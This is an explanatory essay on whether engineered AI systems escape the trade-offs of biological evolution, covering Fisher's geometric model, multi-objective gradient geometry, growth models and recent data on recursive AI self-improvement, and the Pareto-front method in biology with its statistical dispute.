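The difference between mutation and design can be described mathematically. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher described an organism as a point in an n-dimensional trait space, where fitness falls with distance from a single optimum. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* that a mutation in this model can alter every trait at once. It moves the organism a distance r in a random direction.

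Let z be the distance to the optimum and θ the angle between the mutation and the direct route there. After the mutation, the squared distance is z² + r² − 2rz cos θ. The mutation therefore helps only if cos θ > r/2z, a condition that *The probability of improvement in Fisher's geometric model* (2015) also derives. In a space with many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the direct route, and cos θ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. This gives Fisher's approximation, in which Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

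P(the change helps) ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

With r = 0.2 and z = 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.42 for four traits and 0.023 for 400. (The formula is less accurate in low dimensions; the exact value for four traits is 0.44.) On average, the simple organism needs two or three mutations to get a helpful one, and the complex organism needs about 44. For the probability to be 0.42 with 400 traits, mutations would have to be a tenth of the size.

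Smaller steps bring smaller gains, and the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that chance is more likely to eliminate a mutation before it spreads if its benefit is small. H. Allen Orr called the combined effect the "cost of complexity" and found that, in Fisher's model, the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traits. According to Nichol and colleagues, Orr found that the effect is weaker when each mutation affects only some of the traits.

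Fisher's model has many traits but only one objective, so it shows why blind search is slow but not why objectives conflict. *Predicting the prevalence of genetic trade-offs among adaptive substitutions* (Connallon, Czuppon and colleagues, 2025) adds a second optimum, which could represent another habitat or the other sex. A mutation can then bring the organism closer to one optimum and further from the other. Among mutations that help on balance, such trade-offs are more common with more traits and larger mutations. They are rarer when the organism is far from both optima or when the optima lie in similar directions from it.

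Mutations with larger net benefits are also less likely to involve a trade-off. In one of their cases, the organism is at distance 1 from both optima, the directions to the two are 60 degrees apart, and mutations change each trait by a standard deviation of 0.05. Their formula implies that a mutation with a net fitness advantage of 1% has a 69% chance of doing harm in one of the two settings, while for an advantage of 5% the chance is under 5%. Because mutations with trade-offs tend to have weaker net benefits, they are more often lost by chance, which makes them rarer among the mutations that become established than among new ones.

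These results support both sides. Many of the trade-offs in the model arise because mutations occur in random directions, whereas an engineer can choose a direction. But trade-offs also become more common as an organism approaches its optima, so even a long run of joint gains does not guarantee another.

### Directed changes

A step aimed directly at Fisher's optimum helps as long as it is shorter than 2z, however many traits there are. Developers train AI models in a somewhat similar way. For each objective, they can compute a gradient, which gives the direction in parameter space that improves the objective fastest. A small step v improves objective i if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with that objective's gradient gᵢ (gᵢ · v > 0).

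Suppose there are k objectives. A small step that improves all of them exists unless some weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and not all zero, satisfy

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ = 0

It is easy to see why such weights rule out a joint gain. If v improved every objective, the weighted sum of the gains gᵢ · v would be positive, but the equation makes it zero. When there are no such weights, *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) describes how to find a step that works. Take all the weighted averages of the gradients, pick the shortest one, and move in that direction. (The paper minimizes losses, so its signs are reversed.)

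With two objectives, some small step improves both unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. With three objectives and two parameters, it is easier for no step to improve them all. For example, if three gradients of equal length point 120 degrees apart, they add up to zero, and every small step makes at least one objective worse.

How often would this happen by chance? James Wendel answered an equivalent question in 1962. For k random gradients in d dimensions, with every direction as likely as its opposite, the chance that some step improves all the objectives is the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) gives this form as well as the explicit formula:

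P = [C(k−1, 0) + C(k−1, 1) + … + C(k−1, d−1)] / 2ᵏ⁻¹

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. When d is at least k, the probability is 1. In five dimensions, the probability is 256/512, or one half, for ten objectives and about 1% for 20.

*From bocce to positivity* (2014) explains the proof, which is easiest to follow with three gradients in a plane. Each gradient can be kept or reversed, which gives 2³ = 8 equally likely combinations. The three lines through the origin perpendicular to the gradients cut the plane into six regions. Each region contains the steps that improve all three objectives for a different combination. So six of the eight combinations allow a joint gain, and the probability is 3/4, which matches the formula.

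Large AI models have billions of parameters (d) and are tested on far fewer objectives (k). If the gradients were random, there would always be a small step that improved every objective. This result doesn't depend much on the symmetry that Wendel assumed. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull of a random sample* (2021) reports that for independent draws from any one continuous distribution, a joint gain is at least as likely as his formula says. This is probably the best mathematical argument that AI can escape the trade-offs of blind evolution. Fisher showed that extra dimensions make random changes less likely to help, but they also give directed changes more room to avoid conflicts.

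### Where the argument weakens

Real gradients are not random, and they are least random near a Pareto front. For smooth objectives and freely adjustable parameters, the gradient weights that block a joint gain must exist at every point on the front, since otherwise a small step would be a Pareto improvement. Training moves a model towards such points. Wendel's theorem treats gradients as random, so it describes the start of training better than the later stages, where trade-offs matter.

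A joint gain can also be small. If two gradients of length 1 are at right angles, the best compromise improves each objective about 71% as fast as a step of the same length devoted to it alone. If they are about 169 degrees apart, the figure is only 10%. With k gradients of length 1, all at right angles to one another, the rate falls as 1/√k, so it is also 10% when there are 100. Every objective still improves in these cases, but more slowly than it would alone. Developers in a hurry might accept a loss on some objectives to go faster on others, and the result would look like a trade-off even though a joint gain was available.

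A step chosen to improve 50 benchmarks might be effectively random with respect to an ability that nobody measures. If that ability depends on 400 dimensions and is already close to its best, Fisher's calculation applies to it in full, and a step of the size in the earlier example would improve it only about 2% of the time. An engineered system therefore escapes the harms of blind change only for the abilities its designers measure. Sound judgement about research is much harder to score than working code, so it is likely to be one of the abilities that gets worse.

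Some steps in the self-improvement loop, such as rewriting the AI's scaffold or proposing a new architecture, usually have no gradient to follow, so the AI makes an informed guess and tests it. This is much better than random mutation but less reliable than following a gradient. Modular code should help because an edit to one function can leave the others unchanged, which is also why modular organisms adapt faster in Orr's analysis.

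However, failing the gradient test doesn't prove that a system has reached a front. *Effective Front-Descent Algorithms with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that some objectives may still be improvable at a point where no step improves all of them. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that when the losses are not convex, as in neural networks, a point can fail the test and still lie off the front. A larger redesign may then improve all the objectives together, even though no small step could.

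### Predictions

If engineered systems escape biological trade-offs, new systems should keep improving at most things together, including the skills that AI research needs, well after the easy early progress is over. Diminishing returns are compatible with this view, but gains in some abilities should not require losses in others.

Trade-offs that appear in one design should also disappear in the next. If training a model to code makes it worse at planning, a later model should be able to keep the coding skill and recover the planning without losing anything else. As in a test of specialists against generalists, the two models would need similar budgets. Developers would also have to check abilities they weren't trying to improve, because the loss might only have shifted to one of those.

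Finally, different designs should have different weaknesses. If a trade-off comes from one architecture or training method, teams that use others should not keep running into it. The strongest evidence against this view would be independent teams finding that the same two abilities always conflict, even with very different designs and ever larger budgets.

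## The view that other limits matter more

Many researchers who doubt that self-improvement will run away hardly mention trade-offs between abilities. They expect self-improvement to slow down because each improvement is harder to find than the last, or because computing power and human attention run short. If they are right, trade-offs could be real and still make little difference, since these other limits would already be slowing progress.

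### How fast a self-improving system grows

A simple equation relates the speed of improvement to the ability a system already has:

dA/dt = cAʳ

Here A is ability at AI research, c sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly current ability speeds up further improvement. The table shows how many years each doubling of A takes if A starts at 1 and c is 1 per year.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
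|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

For r between 0 and 1, ability still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. At r = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. For r above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and the doublings shorten so quickly that, with r = 2, infinitely many fit into one year. No real system becomes infinitely capable, so the equation must stop applying before then, but ability may already have grown enormously.

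*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), discusses a related formula of Nick Bostrom's, in which the rate of improvement equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that one more unit of improvement takes. If effort grows as A to the power p and recalcitrance as A to the power q, then r = p − q, so rising difficulty alone doesn't keep r below 1. With q = 0.5, for example, growth is hyperbolic if p is above 1.5 and slower than exponential if p is below 1.5.

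Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the central quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a system gains by using its thinking to get better at thinking. He introduces it with the example of the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to k new ones. At k = 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. With the same k from the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

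If the equivalent of k for AI is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. For example, if w units of work yield only log(w) units of extra capacity, which the system then reinvests, a system starting with 1,000 units gains 6.908 units at first, 6.915 after reinvestment, and almost exactly 6.915 each time after that. With k slightly above 1, AI would speed up the economy gradually, and with k far above 1, an explosion would follow. Yudkowsky favours the last case, but the history he reviews follows no single law. In chess, exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in rating. Yet better algorithms gave the program Deep Rybka 3 a rating about 500 points above that of IBM's Deep Blue while running at a fifth of Deep Blue's computing speed.

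Thorstad thinks rapid growth is unlikely to last. Even an AI whose intelligence doubled every two years would take twenty years to become a thousand times more intelligent, so most advocates of an intelligence explosion assume hyperbolic growth. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. A 1960 model of world population was also hyperbolic and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

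Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to over forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them. But chips kept improving exponentially over that period, because companies put so much more money and labour into them. In a self-improving loop, better AI supplies the extra labour. The semiconductor figures therefore show that q is positive, but not that r is below 1.

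Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Whether gains are linear depends heavily on the scale used to measure them. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad's case is strongest against growth over many orders of magnitude. He accepts that falling productivity may not seriously threaten advances slightly beyond current knowledge.

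### Losses inside the loop

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the limits come from the daily work of building models. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March 2026, he argues that an intelligence explosion requires a closed loop in which each model makes bigger improvements than the last and nothing is lost. He accepts that models are becoming central to developing their successors, but he expects enough friction that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

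Much of this friction comes from coordination. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to have similar ideas. Lambert compares the problem to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of the work can go n times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

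1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

With p = 0.9, ten agents finish the job 5.3 times faster, and 10,000 agents finish it only about ten times faster. But p can change. In six months, the share of Anthropic's AI research led by Claude rose from almost none to 26%. If AI takes over enough of the remaining tenth of the job to leave only a hundredth, the maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 100 times.

Running agents in parallel also costs more. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, cites Toby Ord's analysis of OpenAI's results on the SEC-Bench Pro benchmark. Ord estimates that to reach the same score as one agent, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total, and sixteen needed about four times as many. If the agents shared the work evenly, four would finish in half the time and sixteen in a quarter. A lab can keep getting faster results this way, but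 each halving of the time about doubles the cost.

Lambert comes closest to discussing trade-offs when he says that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. He says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the stages after a model's initial training on text, is gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. This means Pareto improvements are hard to find late in development, but it doesn't imply that none exist. Lambert thinks the best researchers succeed because they can make many ideas work together. If models learned that skill, the difficulty would shrink.

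### When one improvement leads to the next

A mathematical model of the loop makes these losses explicit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a ratio that works like the k of a reactor:

R_AI = χa/σ

In this formula, a is how strongly a gain in capability would raise research productivity without obstacles, χ is the share of that effect (between 0 and 1) that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next when R_AI is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

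This matches the threshold at r = 1. Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become. If A is the factor by which the tasks have become cheaper, and we ignore delays and treat χ, a and σ as constants, his equation becomes

dA/dt = cA^(1 + χa − σ)

The exponent is above 1 exactly when χa is greater than σ. More computing power or more researchers can increase c and make progress faster without changing the exponent. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop amplifies itself, and a loop can start amplifying itself before anyone notices a speedup.

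The time an improvement takes to lead to better research also matters, as delay did in the reactor. If R_AI is 2 and this takes six months, the improvement's effects can double at most once every six months, however much computing power the lab adds. Improvements that spread between labs also add to the ratio. If each of two labs has a ratio of 0.8 from its own work and gains another 0.3 from the other's, the combined ratio is 1.1.

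In Burtsev's main scenarios, research gets harder without limit as capability approaches the current approach's maximum. Every burst of self-amplification therefore ends, although a new approach can raise the maximum and start another. When a = 3, the ratio starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and falls below 1 again less than a third of the way to the maximum. Even this brief burst shortens the gap between his markers for human-level and superhuman AI from 72 years to 12, and when a = 15 the gap is less than half a year. But nobody has measured a, χ or σ, so these figures are illustrations of the model, not forecasts.

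The maximum here is a ceiling, but a trade-off could affect the loop through χ. Suppose models propose better ideas but make more mistakes carrying them out, so reviewers reject more of their work. If a/σ is 1.2, a drop in χ from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers R_AI from 1.08 to 0.96. Near the threshold, even a modest loss of reliability could determine whether improvements compound.

Sunehag sets a stricter test, based on the work that improvement takes. A system passes if it helps build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires this to happen generation after generation. Progress can speed up even when a system fails the test, because the amounts of human and machine work needed can change in opposite directions. For example, suppose a lab can supply 100 researcher-hours and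 2,000 machine-hours a day, and can use both at the same time.

| Improvement | Researcher-hours | Machine-hours | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Second | 500 | 6,000 | 5 |
| Third | 250 | 18,000 | 9 |

The second improvement takes half as long as the first, although it needs three times as much machine work. By the third, machines are the bottleneck and improvements start to slow down. The system has only replaced one scarce resource with another, but someone who saw only the first two dates would conclude that it was getting better at improving itself.

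### Where a trade-off enters

The following illustration, with invented numbers, adds a trade-off to the loop. Suppose that research output depends on research skill R and reliability Q:

output = RᵃQ¹⁻ᵃ

Here a is the weight on research skill, unrelated to Burtsev's a. Each step of self-improvement raises R by a small proportion g and lowers Q by τg, where τ is the strength of the trade-off. Output then grows by about

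ag − (1 − a)τg

With a = 0.7 and g = 10%, output grows by 7% a step if there is no trade-off. With τ = 0.5, it still grows by 5.5%. Growth stops only when τ reaches 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, meaning that a 10% gain in skill reduces reliability by about 23%.

In practice, τ would change as the system moved along its front. Suppose the front is R + Q = 100, so every point of skill costs a point of reliability. Then τ equals R/Q. It is 0.5 when R is about 33 and Q about 67, and it rises to 2.33 at the best balance, where R is 70 and Q is 30. Moving there from the starting point raises output by 32% in total. After that, output can grow only if the front moves outward, for example because a new training method raises the total from 100 to 120.

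On any smooth front, once the balance is optimal, a small shift along the front has almost no effect on output, so further growth has to come from moving the front. The trade-off still lowers output. If skill and reliability could both reach 100, output would be 100, but the best balance gives only 54. This 46% loss is the same at every size of front, so in the growth equation it lowers c and leaves r unchanged. With r = 1, each doubling takes 1.84 times as long, but growth remains exponential.

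Conflicts would change r only if they multiplied as the system improved. Suppose research needs k equally important abilities that share a total of B points, so that each gets B/k and output is also B/k. If k stays fixed, r doesn't change. But if more advanced research needs more kinds of ability, and k grows as the square root of B, then output also grows only as the square root of B, which halves r. A loop with r = 1.5 would fall to 0.75, and its growth would steadily slow instead of exploding. Kelly and Hoel probably need this version of the argument, which depends on whether new abilities compete with old ones or build on them.

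### What the pace of AI research can reveal

Recent data suggest that no limit is slowing recursive self-improvement yet. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after its initial training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

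The slow start makes this jump look larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI improved its models mostly in post-training. To explain the jump, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed its earlier trouble with pretraining and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Such a catch-up could produce the same curve without help from AI, and it would not repeat.

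Loss also misses much of what models can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Conversely, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news brief, reports that the sharp break in loss does not appear in two broader capability indices. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use long outputs.

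METR used such an index to assess Anthropic. Its best estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

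Whether the speedup compounds depends on its cause. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed steady. Anthropic may have had the same one-time speedup a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

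Extra computing power could explain some of the rest. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power used for research. If AI doubles effective labour, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast, and if the lab also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its compute as its researchers became more productive. Allowing for this cuts AI's direct share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

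A single speedup isn't enough to determine r, because more computing power or a new method can raise c. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks a more useful question: whether progress would keep accelerating with computing power held fixed. He takes the doubling as evidence against strong claims that a shortage of computing power must already stop extra research labour from helping, but he thinks the shortage could still limit progress later.

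The same data are weaker evidence about trade-offs. In the illustration, rebalancing skill and reliability brings only a limited gain, so sustained fast growth would mean that the front is moving outward or that the system hasn't reached it. Such growth is evidence against the idea that today's models are stuck on a fixed front. But a combined index can rise even when one of its components falls. Output grows by 11% a step if skill rises by 15.7% and reliability stays the same, and also if skill rises by 20% while reliability falls by 10%.

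OpenAI's loss curve is even less informative here because it covers only code, the kind of text AI companies have the most reason to improve on. It also stops before reinforcement learning, so it would not show whether a model lost any abilities during that stage. Detecting a trade-off would require METR or the labs to publish separate scores for abilities such as choosing experiments and checking results, for successive models with known computing budgets.

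## Are living things held at a trade-off front?

Biologists who look for trade-offs rarely have separate scores for each ability either. A finch's beak is easy to measure, but it is much harder to find out how well that beak would do each of the finch's jobs. In *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space*, Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues (2012) proposed looking for signs of trade-offs in the body measurements themselves. If natural selection has brought species to a Pareto front, these measurements should form a simple shape with sharp corners, and the species near the corners should give clues about which tasks conflict.

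### From traits to fitness

Trait space has one axis for each measurable trait, so a beak with a given length, depth and width is a point in three dimensions. A performance function Pᵢ(v) gives how well an animal with traits v does task i. Fitness depends on the traits only through these performances:

fitness = F(P₁(v), P₂(v), …, Pₖ(v))

Biologists usually don't know the exact form of F, but the theory assumes only that fitness rises when any performance improves and none gets worse. F varies from place to place, because cracking seeds matters more where seeds are the main food. The performance functions stay the same, because a beak that can crack a seed on one island can crack the same kind of seed on another.

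Shoval and colleagues assume that each task has an archetype, the best combination of traits for that task, and that performance depends only on distance from the archetype and falls as distance grows. With two tasks, the best designs then lie on the straight line segment between the two archetypes.

To prove this, call the archetypes a₁ and a₂, and take any point v that is not on the segment. Let p be the point nearest to v on the line through both archetypes. If p is on the segment, the path from v to p meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem

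|v − aᵢ|² = |p − aᵢ|² + |v − p|²

and p is closer than v to both archetypes. If p is beyond one end, say a₂, then a₂ itself is closer than v to both. (Its distance from a₂ is zero, and v is at least as far from a₁ as p is, which is further than a₂.) Either way, some point on the segment beats v at both tasks.

No design beats a point on the segment. The distances from such a point to a₁ and a₂ add up to the distance between the archetypes, and no point has a smaller total. Any design closer to one archetype must therefore be further from the other, so the segment is exactly the Pareto front.

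For example, suppose the archetypes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A species at (0.5, 1) is 1.12 from the first and 1.80 from the second. Its projection onto the segment, (0.5, 0), is 0.5 and 1.5 away, so the projection performs better at both tasks. A species at (1.5, 0.5) is past the end of the segment, at distances of 0.71 and 2.55. The archetype (1, 0) performs better at both tasks, with distances of 0 and 2.

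The habitat determines where on the segment a species should end up. If each performance is minus the squared distance from its archetype and fitness is 3P₁ + P₂, the best design is (3a₁ + a₂)/4, which is (0.5, 0) again. Koçillari, Fariselli and colleagues (2018), in *Signature of Pareto optimization in the Escherichia coli proteome*, derive the general formula for performances that fall off in this way:

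v = (w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here wᵢ is the rate at which fitness rises with performance at task i. The formula expresses the same balance of gradients that blocks a joint gain in AI training. Performance at each task improves fastest toward that task's archetype, and on the segment between the two archetypes those directions are exactly opposite.

### More tasks and curved edges

With three tasks the front is a triangle, including its interior, and with four it is a tetrahedron. In general it is a polytope, the smallest convex shape that contains all the archetypes. The proof barely changes. For any v outside the polytope, let p be the point of the polytope nearest to v. The angle at p between v and any archetype is at least 90 degrees, since otherwise moving p slightly towards that archetype would bring it closer to v. So p is closer than v to every archetype.

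This result holds however many traits are measured. If a biologist measures 100 features of beaks that have two tasks, the beaks should still lie on a line in 100-dimensional space. This is a bold prediction, because most possible arrangements of the data would not form a line.

The edges are straight only if all tasks depend on the traits in the same way. But cracking seeds may depend mostly on a beak's depth, and probing flowers mostly on its length. Lines of equal performance are then ellipses with a different shape for each task, and the front is the set of points where an ellipse for one task just touches an ellipse for the other. Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues proved in *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (2013) that with two traits these points form part of a hyperbola.

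The front usually bends only slightly. If one task's performance contours are circles and the other's are ellipses twice as long as they are wide, the front departs from a straight line by at most a sixth of the distance between the archetypes. Shoval and colleagues tried 100,000 random pairs of ellipses and found an average deviation of about 7%, which rose to 21% when very long, thin ellipses were common. In extreme cases, a front for three tasks can break into several pieces. Allowing for curved fronts makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because a triangle with adjustable edges fits more data. Sheftel and colleagues fitted such a triangle by hand to the wings and body masses of 108 bat species.

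### Teeth and beaks

Rodents' three molars are a clear example of a line. Across 29 species, the area of the middle molar is roughly the average of its two neighbours'. Plant eaters are near one end of the line, with molars of equal size, and meat eaters are near the other, where the areas approach a ratio of 2:1:0. Omnivores are in between.

*Multi-objective optimality in biology*, a chapter of Uri Alon's systems biology textbook, describes an experiment in which Kathryn Kavanagh and colleagues disturbed tooth development in rodents by adding signalling molecules or blocking their spread. Most of the altered teeth stayed close to the line, although selection had never acted on them. The way an embryo builds teeth must therefore produce much of the line by itself. A lineage that varies mostly along a line will tend to stay there even if better teeth exist elsewhere. The chapter suggests that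 evolution shaped development to produce useful teeth, which is possible but would need separate evidence.

Some of the altered teeth were far from the line, so other shapes are physically possible. Such teeth may be rare because they chew badly and selection acts against them, or because development seldom produces them. The line could therefore be part of the attainable front or only of the reachable one. Finding out would require testing how well the unusual teeth work.

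Measurements of six species of Darwin's ground finch form a triangle. They cover the wing, the lower leg, and the length, depth and width of the beak. Two combinations of these, roughly body size and beak shape, account for 99% of the variation. The large ground finch, which eats big, hard seeds, is near one corner. The small ground finch, which eats small seeds, is near another, and the cactus finch, which feeds on pollen and nectar when it can, is near the third. As the theory predicts, the medium ground finch is in between and has a mixed diet. The sharp-beaked ground finch also counts as intermediate, but it sometimes drinks the blood of seabirds, which is not one of the three feeding tasks at the corners.

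To test whether such a shape could be an accident, Shoval and colleagues divided the area of the smallest triangle that encloses all the points by the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. This ratio is 1 for a perfect triangle and larger for other shapes, and for the finches it is 1.07. They then made 10,000 artificial data sets by drawing each trait separately from its observed values, which removes any link between the traits. None of these had a ratio as low as the finches'.

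### From corners to tasks

Alon's laboratory turned this approach into a program called Pareto task inference, or ParTI. The user first reduces the traits to a few combinations that capture most of the variation. The program then fits a polytope and compares the fit with fits to shuffled data. It also sorts the species by distance from each corner and checks which other features are most extreme in the nearest group. For example, if the animals nearest a corner all have unusually large litters, the task at that corner probably involves fast reproduction.

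*The Mass-Longevity Triangle* (Szekely, Korem and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to 2,105 species of birds and mammals. On logarithmic axes, body mass and maximum lifespan form a triangle, and shuffled data seldom fit a triangle as well (p = 0.005).

| Corner | Typical mass | Typical lifespan | Extreme features near the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whales | 30 tonnes | 80 years | Smallest and least frequent litters |
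| Shrews | 4.5 grams | 3 years | Largest and most frequent litters |
| Bats | 8 grams | 29 years | Heaviest newborns for their body size |

They infer that shrews breed fast because predators kill many of them, that whales are too big for most predators, and that bats live long because flight protects them. The naked mole rat, which is safe underground, is also near the bat corner, and flightless birds are far from it. These patterns fit the theory, but litter size depends on body mass, so it might well be extreme at a corner of this plot even if the triangle had nothing to do with trade-offs.

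A triangle also shows at best that there are three or more tasks. When Szekely and colleagues added birth weight and female age at maturity for 408 mammals, a fourth corner appeared near pandas and bears. On the original plot, it had been hidden in the middle of the triangle.

Traits can be positively correlated even when tasks conflict. If the best animal for one task is small and short-lived and the best for another is large and long-lived, size and lifespan increase together along the front. AI benchmark scores measure performance rather than traits, so this reasoning does not justify dismissing the lack of a negative correlation between them.

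### Shells that refilled the same triangle

Ammonites, extinct squid relatives with coiled shells, provide the longest record. In *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells*, Tendler, Mayo and Alon (2015) describe each shell by W, how many times wider the spiral becomes with each turn, and D, the ratio of the spiral's inner to outer radius. They studied the genera that lived after each of three mass extinctions, 372, 359 and 252 million years ago.

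Only five genera survived the second extinction and two survived the third, but each time their descendants spread out over nearly the same triangle as before. The triangles for any two of the three periods share between 71% and 84% of the area they cover together. The periods contain 113, 386 and 392 genera.

The ammonite study also compares the corners with the best shapes for particular tasks, which most work of this kind doesn't do.

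| Possible task | Corner of the data (D, W) | Best shape for the task (D, W) |
|---|---|---|
| Most internal space for the shell material | 0.69, 1.35 | 0.67, 1.00 |
| Least drag in water | 0.003, 1.04 | 0, 1 |
| Fastest growth in diameter | 0.004, 4.59 | 0.12, 4.44 |

The match for drag is the most convincing, because it relies on earlier measurements of plexiglass models. The growth formula is weaker evidence, because Tendler and colleagues proposed it to explain a corner they had already found, and they accept that a high W may have helped with swimming instead. With a third measurement, the shape of the shell's opening, the data form a pyramid with five corners. Ammonites refilled only part of this pyramid after the last of the three extinctions.

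### The dispute over false triangles

The standard test treats species as independent, but related species resemble each other because they inherited similar bodies. Edelaar (2013), in *Comment on "Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space"*, argued that this assumption had inflated the statistical significance of most and possibly all of the original examples. For instance, if three branches of a family tree drift apart by chance, their species form three clumps that make a triangle.

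The finch result is especially vulnerable to this criticism because six species provide at most six independent points. Alon's group replied with new tests and stood by its results. In *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, Sun and Zhang (2021) object that the new finch test shows only that the five measurements vary together, which is true of almost any set of biological traits.

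Sun and Zhang also measured how often the method finds a trade-off front where there is none. They simulated 100 species whose traits drifted at random along a family tree, with no selection, and repeated this 100 times. ParTI found a significant front in 75 of the 100 data sets, when a sound test would find one in about five. When all the species were equally related, it found none. Looking for features near the corners did not help rule out the false fronts, because in 72 of the 75, every corner had some feature of its own.

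The freedom to choose how to prepare the data causes false results too. For random data on unrelated individuals, the error rate was 4% with no preparation. It rose to 81% when Sun and Zhang tried ten cutoffs for excluding traits, which meant 40 tests per data set, and counted any significant result. (Forty independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 87% of the time.)

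In *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference*, Adler, Tendler and colleagues (2022) called the criticisms "baseless", though they accepted that the original shuffling ignores ancestry and can exaggerate significance. They also replied that their group published only results that held up under other reasonable ways of preparing the data. A study by another group, Koçillari and colleagues, does not meet that standard. They found a triangle among 3,172 bacterial proteins, but it was no longer significant when they put the traits on a common scale.

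The two sides also disagree about yeast. Sun and Zhang found a triangle in the gene activity of 1,484 strains, each missing one gene. Evolution had no time to adapt these strains to their loss, so Sun and Zhang argued that the triangle did not reflect adaptation. They also found almost the same triangle in repeated measurements of normal yeast. Adler and colleagues replied that growing conditions may have varied slightly between batches, and that yeast has evolved to respond to such changes. When they analysed only the 703 strains that clearly differed from normal yeast, the triangle was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.64). Their explanation is reasonable, but it also shows how easily a defender of the theory can attribute a triangle to adaptation.

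Adler and colleagues introduced a better control for ancestry, called SibSwap. It swaps traits only between species that share an immediate ancestor on the tree, so the shuffled data keep most of the pattern that ancestry created. If ancestry alone produced the triangle, a triangle should fit the shuffled data about as well as it fits the real data. It fits the shuffled data significantly worse for both the ammonites (p = 0.012) and the mass-longevity data (p = 0.024).

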